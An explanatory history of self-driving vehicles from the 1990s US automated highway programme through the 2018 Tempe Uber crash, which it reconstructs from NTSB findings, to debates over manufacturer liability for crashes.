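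The administration's transport bill of spring 1997 did not explicitly extend the consortium's funding. It also proposed cutting the federal share of funding for long-range research with private partners from 80 to 50 per cent. Consortium officials polled the members and concluded that the partnership would probably fold if the lower share applied to it. Federal funding had already fallen short of the plan in two of the first three years, and the demonstration took about 15 per cent of the consortium's total spending. By that summer the consortium had put off choosing a preferred design and was looking at smaller uses, such as automated snowploughs, express buses and convoys of lorries.

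The department replaced the programme with the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, which aimed to help human drivers avoid crashes. The new programme had a good safety case. NHTSA estimated that driver-assistance systems could prevent about 1 million of the country's 6.4 million crashes a year. Urban interstates, the most likely place for automated lanes, carried nearly 15 per cent of traffic but had only 5 per cent of fatal crashes, so automating them could not save many lives. Officials could therefore have preferred driver assistance for safety reasons alone, without believing that the public would reject platoons.

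In October 1997 *Demo '97 A Glimpse Into the Future*, an item in the Federal Highway Administration's research newsletter, still described the automated highway as the agency's largest single research project. The 1991 act had by then expired, and Congress extended it only temporarily, which left the department short of research funds. In December the department told the consortium that all its federal support would end on September 30, 1998. Menzies, in *Review of National Automated Highway System Research Program*, attributes the decision to budget constraints and the department's preference for safety technology that could reach the road sooner. Department officials said that they had not given up on full automation and that driver assistance provided "stepping stones" towards it.

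### What the review committee concluded

Before withdrawing its money, the department had asked the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Research Council, to review the programme. The board appointed 15 experts, who first met at the San Diego demonstration and were still working when the department withdrew. They agreed with the decision and gave three reasons.

The first was the timetable, which gave the consortium seven years to develop, evaluate and choose a specification for a fully automated highway. The committee thought it unlikely to succeed because of "daunting technical, social, and institutional issues". Its members disagreed about whether automated highways would eventually improve safety and capacity, but agreed that any improvement would come gradually, because the technological changes and the public decisions would both take time. The committee also criticized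 the department for never making clear which needs justified the hurry.

The second reason was that the department had asked the consortium both to promote automated highways and to judge them. The Transportation Research Board gives the example of the design that put automated cars in mixed traffic. The consortium's models indicated that this would add little or nothing to capacity and safety, which was a good reason to drop the design. But many state officials disliked the cost of dedicated lanes, and mixed traffic needed the fewest changes to the roads, so the consortium was reluctant to eliminate it and lose support.

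The consortium's promotion of automated highways also affected how it reported social questions. It concluded that liability, environmental and infrastructure problems would resemble those of ordinary roads, a finding the committee called "especially optimistic and highly conjectural". It also reported that a workshop on land use had found that automated highways would have minimal impact, but the committee found no such conclusion in the workshop's draft report. The committee judged that the consortium tended throughout to emphasize findings that favoured early deployment and to play down the others.

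The consortium put most of its effort into technical matters such as obstacle detection, platooning and lane-keeping, and its early work on liability and the environment was cursory. Those questions were still open in 1998, but nobody had seriously tried to settle them. The programme's failure to resolve these social obstacles is therefore weak evidence that they were insoluble.

The committee's third reason was that the consortium made decisions by consensus and had a fixed membership and budgets allocated in advance. That made it slow to respond when its funding fell, the department's priorities changed, or its own research supported a different course. The committee still called the consortium "bold and innovative". The committee also recommended that the department continue long-range research on communication between vehicles and roads, pay more attention to how drivers behave, and commission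 an independent evaluation of the consortium's technical work.

### Whether the technology was ready

The committee lacked the time for a full technical evaluation and chose to answer only the department's questions about the programme. It did not assess whether the technology worked, so its agreement with the withdrawal is not a judgement on the technology. In its preface, the committee notes that others had questioned whether automated systems that tolerate failures could feasibly be built and maintained, and had doubted whether motorists could use them safely, but these were not the committee's own findings.

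The preliminary studies cover the engineering in more detail and describe several unsolved problems. The Federal Highway Administration's summary ranked detecting obstacles among the harder ones, because so many different things can fall or wander onto a motorway. The proposals included sensors, fences and heavy fines for drivers who dropped their loads. Software errors were another problem, because testing reveals an error only if it reproduces the exact conditions that trigger it, and reproducing all such conditions for a large program would take unreasonably long. According to the summary, some errors would reach the road, so the rest of the system should be designed to make them cause delays rather than crashes.

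Brakes presented a more basic conflict between safety and capacity. Suppose two cars are travelling at about 100 km/h, and the front car can brake at 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity but the rear car at only 0.72 times. By the summary's calculation, they need a gap of 37 metres to rule out a collision. If every car is five metres long and keeps that gap, the lane carries about 2,400 cars an hour, hardly more than the 2,200 that the consortium assumed for human drivers.

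Shorter gaps would restore the capacity, but only if the cars' brakes were closely matched, the leading car never braked harder than the weakest car behind it could, or the passengers accepted the risk of a bump. One contractor, Calspan, examined a stricter rule that every car must be able to stop in time even if a heavy object fell into its path. The automated highway was then less efficient than an ordinary one. Public demands for safety and the limits of the hardware were thus parts of the same problem, consistent with the view that society makes the engineering harder by expecting more of it.

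Cheon blamed the programme's failure partly on "technology-optimism" and considered the legal, institutional and societal challenges just as critical as the technical ones. This view is more defensible than the claim that social obstacles stopped a technology that was ready for use. Removing only the technical obstacles, or only the social, legal and institutional ones, would probably not have opened an automated highway much sooner. If a state had offered a free lane and complete protection from lawsuits in 1997, the consortium would still have had no chosen design to install and no proven way to keep a platoon safe when something failed. If the engineers had perfected the platoons, the states would still have had to find money for lanes that almost no cars could use.

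How much the technical obstacles mattered compared with the social ones depends on what the automation was for. If the aim was to fit more cars on the road, even perfect sensors would not have removed the need for a dedicated lane, because human drivers in the same lane would have kept their usual gaps. The problems of money, fairness and transition would therefore have remained. If the aim was only to free the driver from driving, the lane served mostly to keep out unpredictable traffic that the cars could not handle.

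## The claim that the law was the last obstacle, and the missed deadlines, 2004 to 2022

In the decade after the automated highway programme ended, better sensors, maps and software made its special lane look unnecessary. By 2012 some reporters were writing that engineers had solved most of the problem and that the law had become the main obstacle.

### From the desert races to Google's cars

DARPA, the research agency of the American defence department, held three races for vehicles with nobody on board. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile desert course, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over 7 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, led by Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen. *Notes on Autonomous Cars*, an online collection of excerpts, dates the modern era from that race. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets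 of a disused air base, where six cars finished a course on which they had to obey traffic rules among other robots and human drivers.

Navlab 5 and VaMP had relied mainly on cameras, so their software had to infer the distances that lidar measures directly. Stanley's lasers could map the ground only about 25 metres ahead, which was not far enough for racing speeds. Its software therefore learned how ground that the lasers had shown to be flat was coloured in the camera image, and looked for the same colours further away. It kept relearning as the surface changed. By 2007 most finishers carried a spinning unit with 64 lasers that scanned all round the car.

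Engineers also began to map routes in advance, as Waymo still does, so that the car mainly had to detect objects that were not on the map. Machine-learning software trained on examples that people had labelled then classified these objects as cars, cyclists or pedestrians.

The 2007 course had no pedestrians or traffic lights. Stanford's entry, Junior, drove by switching between a fixed set of behaviours, and its designers knew that traffic rules could leave it with no legal move. If that happened, Junior eventually fell back on a general route planner that ignored the rules.

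Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 and hired leading engineers from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. Its cars covered more than 100,000 miles before the company announced them in October 2010. Those miles could not show that the cars were as safe as human drivers, because each car had a person at the wheel and the total distance was less than people drive, on average, between police-recorded crashes.

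The rides still impressed reporters. *Let the Robot Drive* (2012), a *Wired* cover story, opens with Chris Urmson of Google behind the wheel of a Prius driving itself on a Californian motorway. The laser had almost certainly detected a chunk of foam insulation on the shoulder, but the team made a note to help the car identify the object. In *Yes, Driverless Cars Know the Way to San Jose* (Fountain, 2012), a Google employee drives through the local streets himself and turns the system on after joining the motorway.

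### "Ahead of the law"

In October 2010 Bernard Lu, a lawyer at California's Department of Motor Vehicles, told The New York Times that "the technology is ahead of the law in many areas", since dozens of the state's laws assumed a human driver. He also agreed with Google that its tests were legal, because the person at the wheel could override the computer. The following year the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in the same newspaper that the driverless car was "illegal in all 50 states". He wanted politicians to speed up safety trials and to promise limits on liability for cars that passed.

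The claim spread in January 2012, after lawyers, engineers and officials met at Santa Clara University in Silicon Valley. Markoff (2012), in *Collision in the Making Between Self-Driving Cars and How the World Works*, reported their warning that society had only begun to deal with the changes it would need to make. One summary of this New York Times article added that the legal questions "might pose far more problems than the technological ones". The Christian Science Monitor's *Google speeds toward a future with driverless cars* went further, saying that "the technological hurdles have mostly been met by now". Pickens, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law* on the technology site Slashdot, called the cars "now largely workable".

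The meeting gave less support to the claim that the law was the last obstacle than the coverage suggests. According to the blogger Brad Templeton's *SCU conference on legal issues of robocars* (2012), the Stanford engineer Sven Beiker described challenges there that put fully autonomous cars two decades away. Some of the supposed legal problems were partly technical. Kreindler (2012), in *Google's Autonomous Cars Face Legal, Practical Challenges*, listed whether a car could stop for police officers or construction workers. Even if a law required cars to obey hand signals, engineers would still have to make the cars recognize them.

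Other writers of the time thought that both technical and legal work remained. Popular Science's *Who Is To Blame When A Robotic Car Crashes?* described a technological leap from prototypes that could keep to a lane to cars that could edge through roadworks while their owners slept. It also described a legal leap from the driver's liability to the manufacturer's, which it said could make adoption "perhaps even impossible". A 2012 paper by Pinto, excerpted in *Notes on Autonomous Cars*, found that Google had no technical solution for a car developing a fault on the road, and that the company relied on the test driver to take over.

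Three years later, Inside Science's *When Driver Error Becomes Programming Error* (2015) repeated that the technology was ahead of the law, and reported that a Stanford car had come within fractions of a second of a champion amateur driver on a racetrack. A racetrack has no oncoming traffic, and Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer who presented the car, was more interested in ordinary streets. If an illegally parked car blocks the lane beside a double line, almost any human driver will cross the line to get past, but a car programmed never to break the law may stay stopped behind it. Changing the law would let the car cross, but its software would still have to determine when crossing was safe.

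### Whether the cars were illegal at all

Bryant Walker Smith, then a fellow at Stanford Law School, checked the claim that the law prohibited self-driving cars. Smith (2013), *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, found no law that categorically prohibited them. The full study, Smith (2014), which has the same title, starts from the principle that people may do whatever the law does not forbid. It covers the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, federal vehicle regulations and the vehicle codes of all 50 states.

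The first state laws on self-driving cars, in Nevada, Florida and California, therefore mainly regulated the cars rather than legalized them. Nevada required special registration of both the vehicle and its operator, while Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required neither.

The Geneva Convention was one of the harder obstacles, because it has the force of federal law and no state can repeal it. It requires every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Smith thought that Google's test cars complied, since a person could intervene at any point, and that a car with nobody at the wheel probably would too, if it drove at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human. On this reading, the car's legal status depended partly on how well engineers could make it drive.

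Legally Sociable's *A summary* (2013) quotes Smith's conclusion about self-driving cars, that current law might still "discourage their introduction or complicate their operation". New York required drivers to keep one hand on the wheel, and the District of Columbia required their full attention, rules that would have removed much of the benefit of automation. A company might reasonably hesitate to spend billions on a product that was only probably legal. According to Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, Smith later pointed out that a state friendly to the cars could conclude that its laws already allowed them, while a hostile state could conclude the opposite.

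That left companies free to start in the friendly states. Smith's argument refutes Cowen's claim about all 50 states, but not the narrower claim that legal uncertainty, especially about liability, made companies cautious. In 2015 Smith expected the legal problems to slow self-driving cars but not stop them.

### The forecasts

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin attended the signing of California's law on self-driving cars and predicted that the public would have such cars within five years. Carmakers followed with dates of their own. Nissan, under Carlos Ghosn, promised several models by 2020, and Mark Fields of Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Elon Musk of Tesla promised that a car would drive itself across the United States. Google's project, which became Waymo in 2016, later announced plans for a very large fleet.

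| Who | When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sven Beiker, Stanford | January 2012 | Fully autonomous cars are about 20 years away | Not yet due. In 2026 no car could drive itself everywhere |
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | The public will have self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
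| Nissan | August 2013 | Several self-driving models by 2020 | In 2020 Nissan's cars still needed a supervising driver |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | A Level 4 car with no steering wheel, in a ride service by 2021 | Ford never launched it |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York, with no human control, by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Waymo | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 |

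Executives had reason to sound optimistic in public because they wanted to attract investors and engineers. Their missed dates show that the work took longer than they expected, but legal problems can cause delays as easily as technical ones. Brin's missed forecast is more informative because he made it as a California bill was removing some of the legal doubt. Google had spent about $140,000 in a year lobbying for the bill, a trivial amount compared with the cost of developing the car.

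### The technical objections

Steven Shladover, the Berkeley researcher who had urged caution at the 1997 workshop in San Diego, argued in *Scientific American* in 2016 that self-driving software would have to run for millions of hours without a dangerous failure to match American drivers, who have a fatal crash roughly once in every three million hours on the road. He also argued that nobody had a practical way to verify that such a complex program would do so. He expected automation in restricted settings much sooner, but thought a car able to drive anywhere was unlikely before about 2075.

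Rare situations are a large part of the difficulty. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a car encounters each kind once in a million miles. It will encounter one every 100 miles on average. If engineers train the car to handle half of the kinds, it will still encounter an unfamiliar one every 200 miles, and each remaining kind is so rare that the test fleet may never have encountered it.

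Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, also regarded this "large tail" of cases as the key to safety. In a January 2017 essay, he wrote more about how hard it is to predict people. On the narrow streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, pedestrians cross wherever they like, after checking that the driver has seen them. In winter they walk in the road because of snow on the pavements. At a stop sign, a driver has to work out whether the people on the corner are about to cross, chatting, or waiting for a school bus. A car that waits for all of them will block the street, but one that moves off too readily will eventually hit someone.

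Some readers of the essay thought engineers could fix this. One suggested that a car could wiggle its front wheels or flash a headlight to tell a pedestrian to go first, and Brooks liked the idea. Even with such signals, the car would still have to work out what pedestrians intend to do. Another reader noted that pedestrians in Berkeley check far less before stepping out than those in Cambridge, so software that worked in one city might misjudge people in another.

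Level 2 and Level 3 systems deal with these gaps by relying on a human to step in, but someone who has little to do stops paying attention, and may need several seconds to look up, understand the situation and act. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels nearly 500 feet in five seconds. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, running on its Autopilot driver-assistance system, hit a lorry's trailer. According to *Mind, Machine, and Society*, a 2018 Harvard thesis, neither the car nor Brown braked, and Brown had earlier posted videos of himself driving with his hands off the wheel.

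Google had already seen this problem among its own employees. It lent them cars for their commutes, and cabin cameras showed them neglecting the road. In 2014 the project abruptly switched to developing a slow car with no steering wheel or pedals (Markoff, 2017, *Robot Cars Can't Count on Us in an Emergency*). This made the engineering harder, because software now had to handle every situation that Google had been leaving to the driver.

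Brooks's doubts were social as well as technical. He thought engineers would build reasonable Level 4 systems "in the not too distant future", but that social problems would confine them to small areas. He expected pedestrians and other drivers to feel contempt for cars that were either pushy or timid, and some to bully them. He also expected owners to behave badly, for example by leaving an empty car to circle the block while they shopped, or sending one to hold a place in the queue outside a school. He thought fierce public resistance would follow during trials and early services.

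Much of that predicted hostility had a technical cause, since people would resent the cars for failing to understand them. The empty car circling the block is a different problem, because better driving would make it more common. Brooks also expected ride services to start in well-defined parts of major cities where pedestrians mostly obey the signals, which is close to what happened. The technical objections were limited because a company did not need a car that could drive anywhere if it could find enough streets where its car drove well.

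### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system. Its only occupant was a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

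| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and travelling along the next lane |
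| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane. The system planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path. The system registered an emergency and held back its brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path. An alarm sounded and the system planned to slow gradually |
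| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new classification | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The car could have stopped in that distance with about a quarter of the maximum braking that Uber allowed, but the software failed to predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving steadily across the road. It then assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay put. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to consider that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing that way.

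Two decisions about braking then removed the remaining protection. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause after the system detected an emergency, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was meant to let the system check the hazard or the safety driver take over, but the system did not warn the driver that it had begun. The engineers had also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and its increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds, but the car had only 1.2. If even full braking could not prevent a collision, the software would slow the car only gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

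The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Those simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the system would have performed. Uber solved the radar and braking conflicts within nine months of the crash.

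With the brakes held back, it was up to Vasquez to stop the car. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 per cent of the time. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the last time from six seconds until one second before impact. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that, according to her lawyers, the show was on her personal phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her and that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

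She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB attributed her inattention to automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that nearly always works. Uber had made this more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. It had cameras facing its safety drivers but rarely checked the video, although it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. Uber also had no safety division or formal safety plan.

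Arizona had asked for neither. A 2015 order by the governor allowed testing with or without a person in the car, as long as someone could direct the vehicle if necessary. A second order, 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies testing empty cars but nothing similar from those with a safety driver. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but in late 2019 other companies could still test the same way Uber had. The NTSB named the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. It also criticized NHTSA, the federal regulator, for leaving safety reports voluntary and not evaluating the ones it received.

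Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The county attorney's office in Phoenix had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. The attorney there found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). In September 2020 the Phoenix office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber, the state and Herzberg also bore responsibility, 12News reported. The NTSB had largely agreed with that account of the causes, although its investigations do not determine legal guilt.

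The law barely limited Uber in Tempe, but the company's car failed to predict the path of an ordinary pedestrian while its safety driver watched something else. Tighter rules came after the crash, and Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that it had significantly influenced the testing guidance they published that July. Uber resumed testing there in December with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles an hour. NHPR reported that the crash also slowed companies whose cars had not been involved. Uber's system is not a fair measure of the whole industry, however, because Waymo was already running a few cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.

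### Closures in places that allowed driverless cars

Several companies gave up in the next few years. Starsky Robotics drove a lorry with nobody on board along a Florida motorway in June 2019 and closed in early 2020. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, blamed both the slow progress of machine learning and investors who did not value safety work. Uber sold its self-driving division in December 2020, and Lyft sold its own in 2021. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, which had been running cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin since May.

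Florida and Texas allowed driverless operation, so Starsky and Argo had the permission that some commentators in 2012 had thought the industry lacked. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said profitable self-driving cars at scale were still a long way off and Ford would put its money into driver assistance. Congress had failed to pass a 2017 bill that would have allowed many more cars without steering wheels, but Argo did not need the bill because its cars had steering wheels.

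Financial pressure may also have played a part. Uber was losing heavily when it sold its division during the pandemic, and investors became more cautious in 2022 as interest rates rose. Companies can run out of money while their technology is improving. But investors had been willing to wait for years, and a finished robotaxi that could already earn a profit in Florida or Texas would have been worth keeping. Liability is harder to rule out, because a state can let cars drive without a human and still not limit what a jury can award after a crash. Farley, however, gave cost and time as his reasons.

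By January 2019 California had issued 62 permits for testing with a safety driver and one, to Waymo, for testing without. Waymo had still not used the driverless permit when the NTSB completed its report that November. The company was concentrating on Arizona, where it needed no such permit, so the delay may partly reflect its choice of where to begin. But even there, Waymo did not open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, although the state had allowed cars with nobody inside since 2015. The service began in about 50 square miles of suburbs with wide roads and good weather.

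Waymo may have kept its service small and on easy streets, in a state with hardly any restrictions, because its technology could not yet handle more. Or it may have thought its cars drove about as well as people but feared the reaction to a single death, particularly after the fatal crash in Tempe. The evidence from these years counts heavily against the claim that the cars were ready and only the law stood in their way, but it does not show how much time Waymo spent making its cars competent and how much it spent making them safer than the drivers around them.

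## Who pays for a crash when no one is driving, 1993 to 2026

A jury in Florida or Texas could still find a company liable for a crash even if the company had permission to run driverless cars there. Since the early 1990s, lawyers have warned that lawsuits could keep a self-driving car off the market even if it reduced crashes, because its maker would have to pay for those that still happened.

### The argument in the 1990s

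While planning automated highways, the Federal Highway Administration paid a San Francisco law firm to study the legal risks. In *Advanced Vehicle Control Systems*, Roberts, Hightower and colleagues (1993) thought systems that took over the driving were more likely to lead to product liability claims than any other highway technology under consideration. People in an automated car would have no more control over it than passengers have over a bus, so they would blame the companies behind it. The lawyers warned that "sufficiently staggering" potential liability would discourage these companies.

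Some existing rules added to companies' legal risk. A victim could often collect the whole award from any company that shared the blame, so a dealer who was 1 per cent at fault might have to pay all of it if the others could not. Meeting a federal safety standard helped a company's defence, but in some states a jury could still find the company negligent for not doing more.

Ayers (1994) gave the main economic reply in *Tort Reform and "Smart" Highways*, a study for Virginia's transport department. Crash losses are a cost of driving, and drivers already pay most of them through insurance. If the law moved that cost to manufacturers, they would add it to the price of the car, and drivers would still pay it. Protecting manufacturers would leave taxpayers or victims with part of the cost and give manufacturers less reason to build safe systems.

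Ayers saw one weakness in this reply. People underestimate both their risk of serious injury and what it would cost them, so they might refuse to pay the full price of a safer car. That gave the government a plausible reason to help with collision avoidance and automated highways, although Ayers doubted anyone could calculate the right amount of help.

The federal government was less worried. The Department of Transportation's *Nontechnical Constraints and Barriers to Implementation of Intelligent Vehicle-Highway Systems* (1994), a report to Congress, found no evidence that fear of liability had held back any product, and concluded that it was too early to legislate. Many companies were taking part in the automated highway programme without legal protection. But joining a subsidized research project is a small commitment compared with selling cars to the public, so their participation was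 weak evidence of what carmakers would do later. *Liability and ITS*, a paper addressed partly to foreign companies, also argued that the fears were unjustified, though it acknowledged that automation takes over some of the driver's functions.

### How a safer car can cost its maker more

By 2012 Google's cars were on Californian roads, and the question of who pays for a crash was less remote. Marchant and Lindor (2012), in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, started from a federal study of 5,471 crashes. Drivers were the main cause of 5,096, and vehicle problems were the main cause of only 130. Fully automated cars should crash far less often, but in most of the remaining crashes the system will have failed or met something its designers had not planned for, and injured people will then sue the maker.

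Some invented figures show the problem:

| | Human drivers | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 100 | 20 |
| Average payment per crash | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Total bill | $5 million | $2 million |
| Who pays | Drivers' insurers | The maker |

Crashes fall by 80 per cent and their total cost falls by $3 million, but the manufacturer's share rises from almost nothing to $2 million. A company that considered only its own legal costs would keep selling ordinary cars.

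The payment per crash doubles in this example because a carmaker can pay more than a motorist. Many drivers carry little insurance, and the law professors Abraham and Rabin (2019) point out in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* that injured people almost never try to collect from a driver's own money. Some of the increase may therefore be fuller compensation for the same injuries, in which case the $5 million understates the harm that human drivers do. The average payment would have to reach $250,000 before the self-driving cars cost as much in total as the human drivers.

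Marchant and Lindor doubted that a good overall safety record would protect a maker in court. Vaccines save many lives, but their makers faced so many lawsuits that Congress had to intervene. In the 1990s General Motors defended a pickup truck with fuel tanks outside its frame by arguing that the truck was safer overall than most vehicles. A Georgia jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages, on top of compensation. An appeals court threw out the verdict in 1994, so the case is better evidence of how angry a jury can get than of what companies end up paying. Marchant and Lindor also cite research on "betrayal aversion", people's especially strong reaction when something meant to protect them causes harm.

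The RAND Corporation's 2014 guide for policymakers, *Autonomous vehicle technology*, took up an earlier warning that liability could stop manufacturers from developing cars that would benefit society. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) still ranked manufacturers' concerns about liability among the greatest obstacles to rapid deployment, and concluded that those concerns were justified.

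### Whether the maker can pass the cost on

Ayers's reply about prices works well for the average cost. Americans have roughly one police-recorded injury crash for every 2 million miles they drive, so 100 such crashes happen over about 200 million miles. Spread over that distance, the human drivers' $5 million comes to 2.5 cents a mile and the maker's $2 million to 1 cent. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would pay the maker an extra $120 and should save $300 on insurance.

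This works only if insurers lower their premiums, which they may be slow to do without years of claims records, and buyers take the saving into account. A robotaxi company has an easier task because it sells rides. It can add a cent a mile to the fare, and its passengers don't need to put a value on an unlikely injury.

A very large award is harder to pass on. A $100 million award would add 50 cents to each of those 200 million miles, and a start-up whose cars had driven a tenth as far would need $5 a mile to cover it. Insurance can spread the risk, but insurers charge more when they cannot estimate it. Unpredictable awards therefore probably deter companies, especially small ones, more than the average cost of a crash does.

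In a 2014 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, John Villasenor saw no reason to expect courts to fail with self-driving cars, since they had spent half a century applying product liability law to new technologies. He argued that the threat of lawsuits would give companies a strong incentive to build safe cars, and that the cars could go on sale before every question of liability was settled. He cited electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid and had saved more than 2,200 lives in three years without overwhelming the courts.

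Stability control is an imperfect comparison because the driver remains responsible for the car. Evidence from cruise control, which also assists a driver, is mixed. The Department of Transportation wrote in 1994 that it had led to very few product liability suits, but Marchant and Lindor later found dozens, and plaintiffs had often won. Villasenor largely agreed with Marchant and Lindor about the law but disagreed about how much it would cost manufacturers. In 2014 no company had sold a driverless car, so there were no cases to settle the question.

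Google's Chris Urmson was not worried either. According to the blogger James Bacon, Urmson told a conference in October 2013 that data from the cars would show who was responsible for a crash, and he showed the data from a Google car that another driver had rear-ended. Such data help the maker when its car drove well, but they can also help the other side, as Uber's data would have after the Tempe crash.

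### Proving that software is defective

Someone who sues over a dangerous product usually has to prove that it was defective. American law recognizes three main kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, as when a company accidentally installs unfinished braking software in one car. A failure to warn means the maker gave inadequate instructions or did not disclose a known danger. A design defect affects every car built to the same design, and Marchant and Lindor expected this kind to matter most for automated driving.

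Courts often use a risk-utility test to judge a design. The injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk without making the product much less useful or much more expensive. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family over the Tempe crash, but if the case had gone to trial, the family's lawyer could have proposed a design without Uber's one-second braking pause and hired an engineer to simulate the crash with that design. Uber could have answered that the car would then brake violently at false alarms, and the jury would have weighed the two dangers against each other.

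Marchant and Lindor thought that manufacturers would nearly always lose this kind of argument, because the jury compares the car with a slightly better version of itself rather than with a human driver. After the crash, an expert knows which situation the designers missed and can propose a small change that would have dealt with it. The cost of that change seems small compared with a death, but before the crash the engineers had an almost endless list of possible small improvements and no way of knowing which one would matter.

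Engineers wrote the one-second pause as an explicit rule, so an expert could identify it. In software that learns from data, a decision not to brake may depend on millions of numerical settings set during training. The injured person's expert might argue that the company should have trained the system on more examples of people pushing bicycles. To prove it, the expert would need the training data and enough computing power to retrain the system, and would then have to show that the new version avoids this crash without causing others, for example by braking for shadows. By the time of the trial, the company may have replaced the original software several times.

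These costs are a problem for injured people as well as makers. If the experts cost $300,000, a lawyer who works for a third of the award has no reason to take a $100,000 claim to trial. Makers may therefore face few lawsuits over minor injuries but very expensive ones over deaths. In Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin predict that the present system will become "inordinately difficult to apply".

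### Proposals for a different rule

Lawyers and policy researchers have proposed several alternatives, which differ mainly in what an injured person has to show and who pays:

| Proposal | What the injured person must show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Careful-driver standard | A careful human driver would have avoided the crash | The company responsible for the software |
| Strict maker responsibility | The injury arose from the operation of a highly automated car | The makers |
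| Compensation fund | The fund covers the injury | Usually the makers, through a tax or levy |
| Federal limits on lawsuits | A defect, if the law still allows the claim | The maker up to the limit, then victims or taxpayers |

Law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman favour a version of the careful-driver standard. The court would examine how the car behaved, as it does after an ordinary crash, and would not need to examine the software. The NTSB thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her less hard, so her family would have had a strong claim under this standard. But the standard excuses a maker when no human could have reacted in time, even if a well-designed computer could have.

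Abraham and Rabin modelled strict maker responsibility on workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Makers would finance a national scheme for bodily injuries. In return, injured people would give up most of their rights to sue, with exceptions such as claims for punitive damages. In the earlier example, the maker would pay for all 20 crashes, including any that involved no defect, but payments would be more predictable and lawyers and experts would cost less. Crashes between automated and ordinary cars are harder to include in the scheme, and Abraham and Rabin consider several ways of handling them.

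The scheme would start when highly automated cars made up about a quarter of registered vehicles. The United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, so the threshold would be more than 70 million self-driving cars, over 20,000 times the size of Waymo's fleet in early 2026. Until then the present rules would apply, so the scheme would not help the first companies to deploy self-driving cars.

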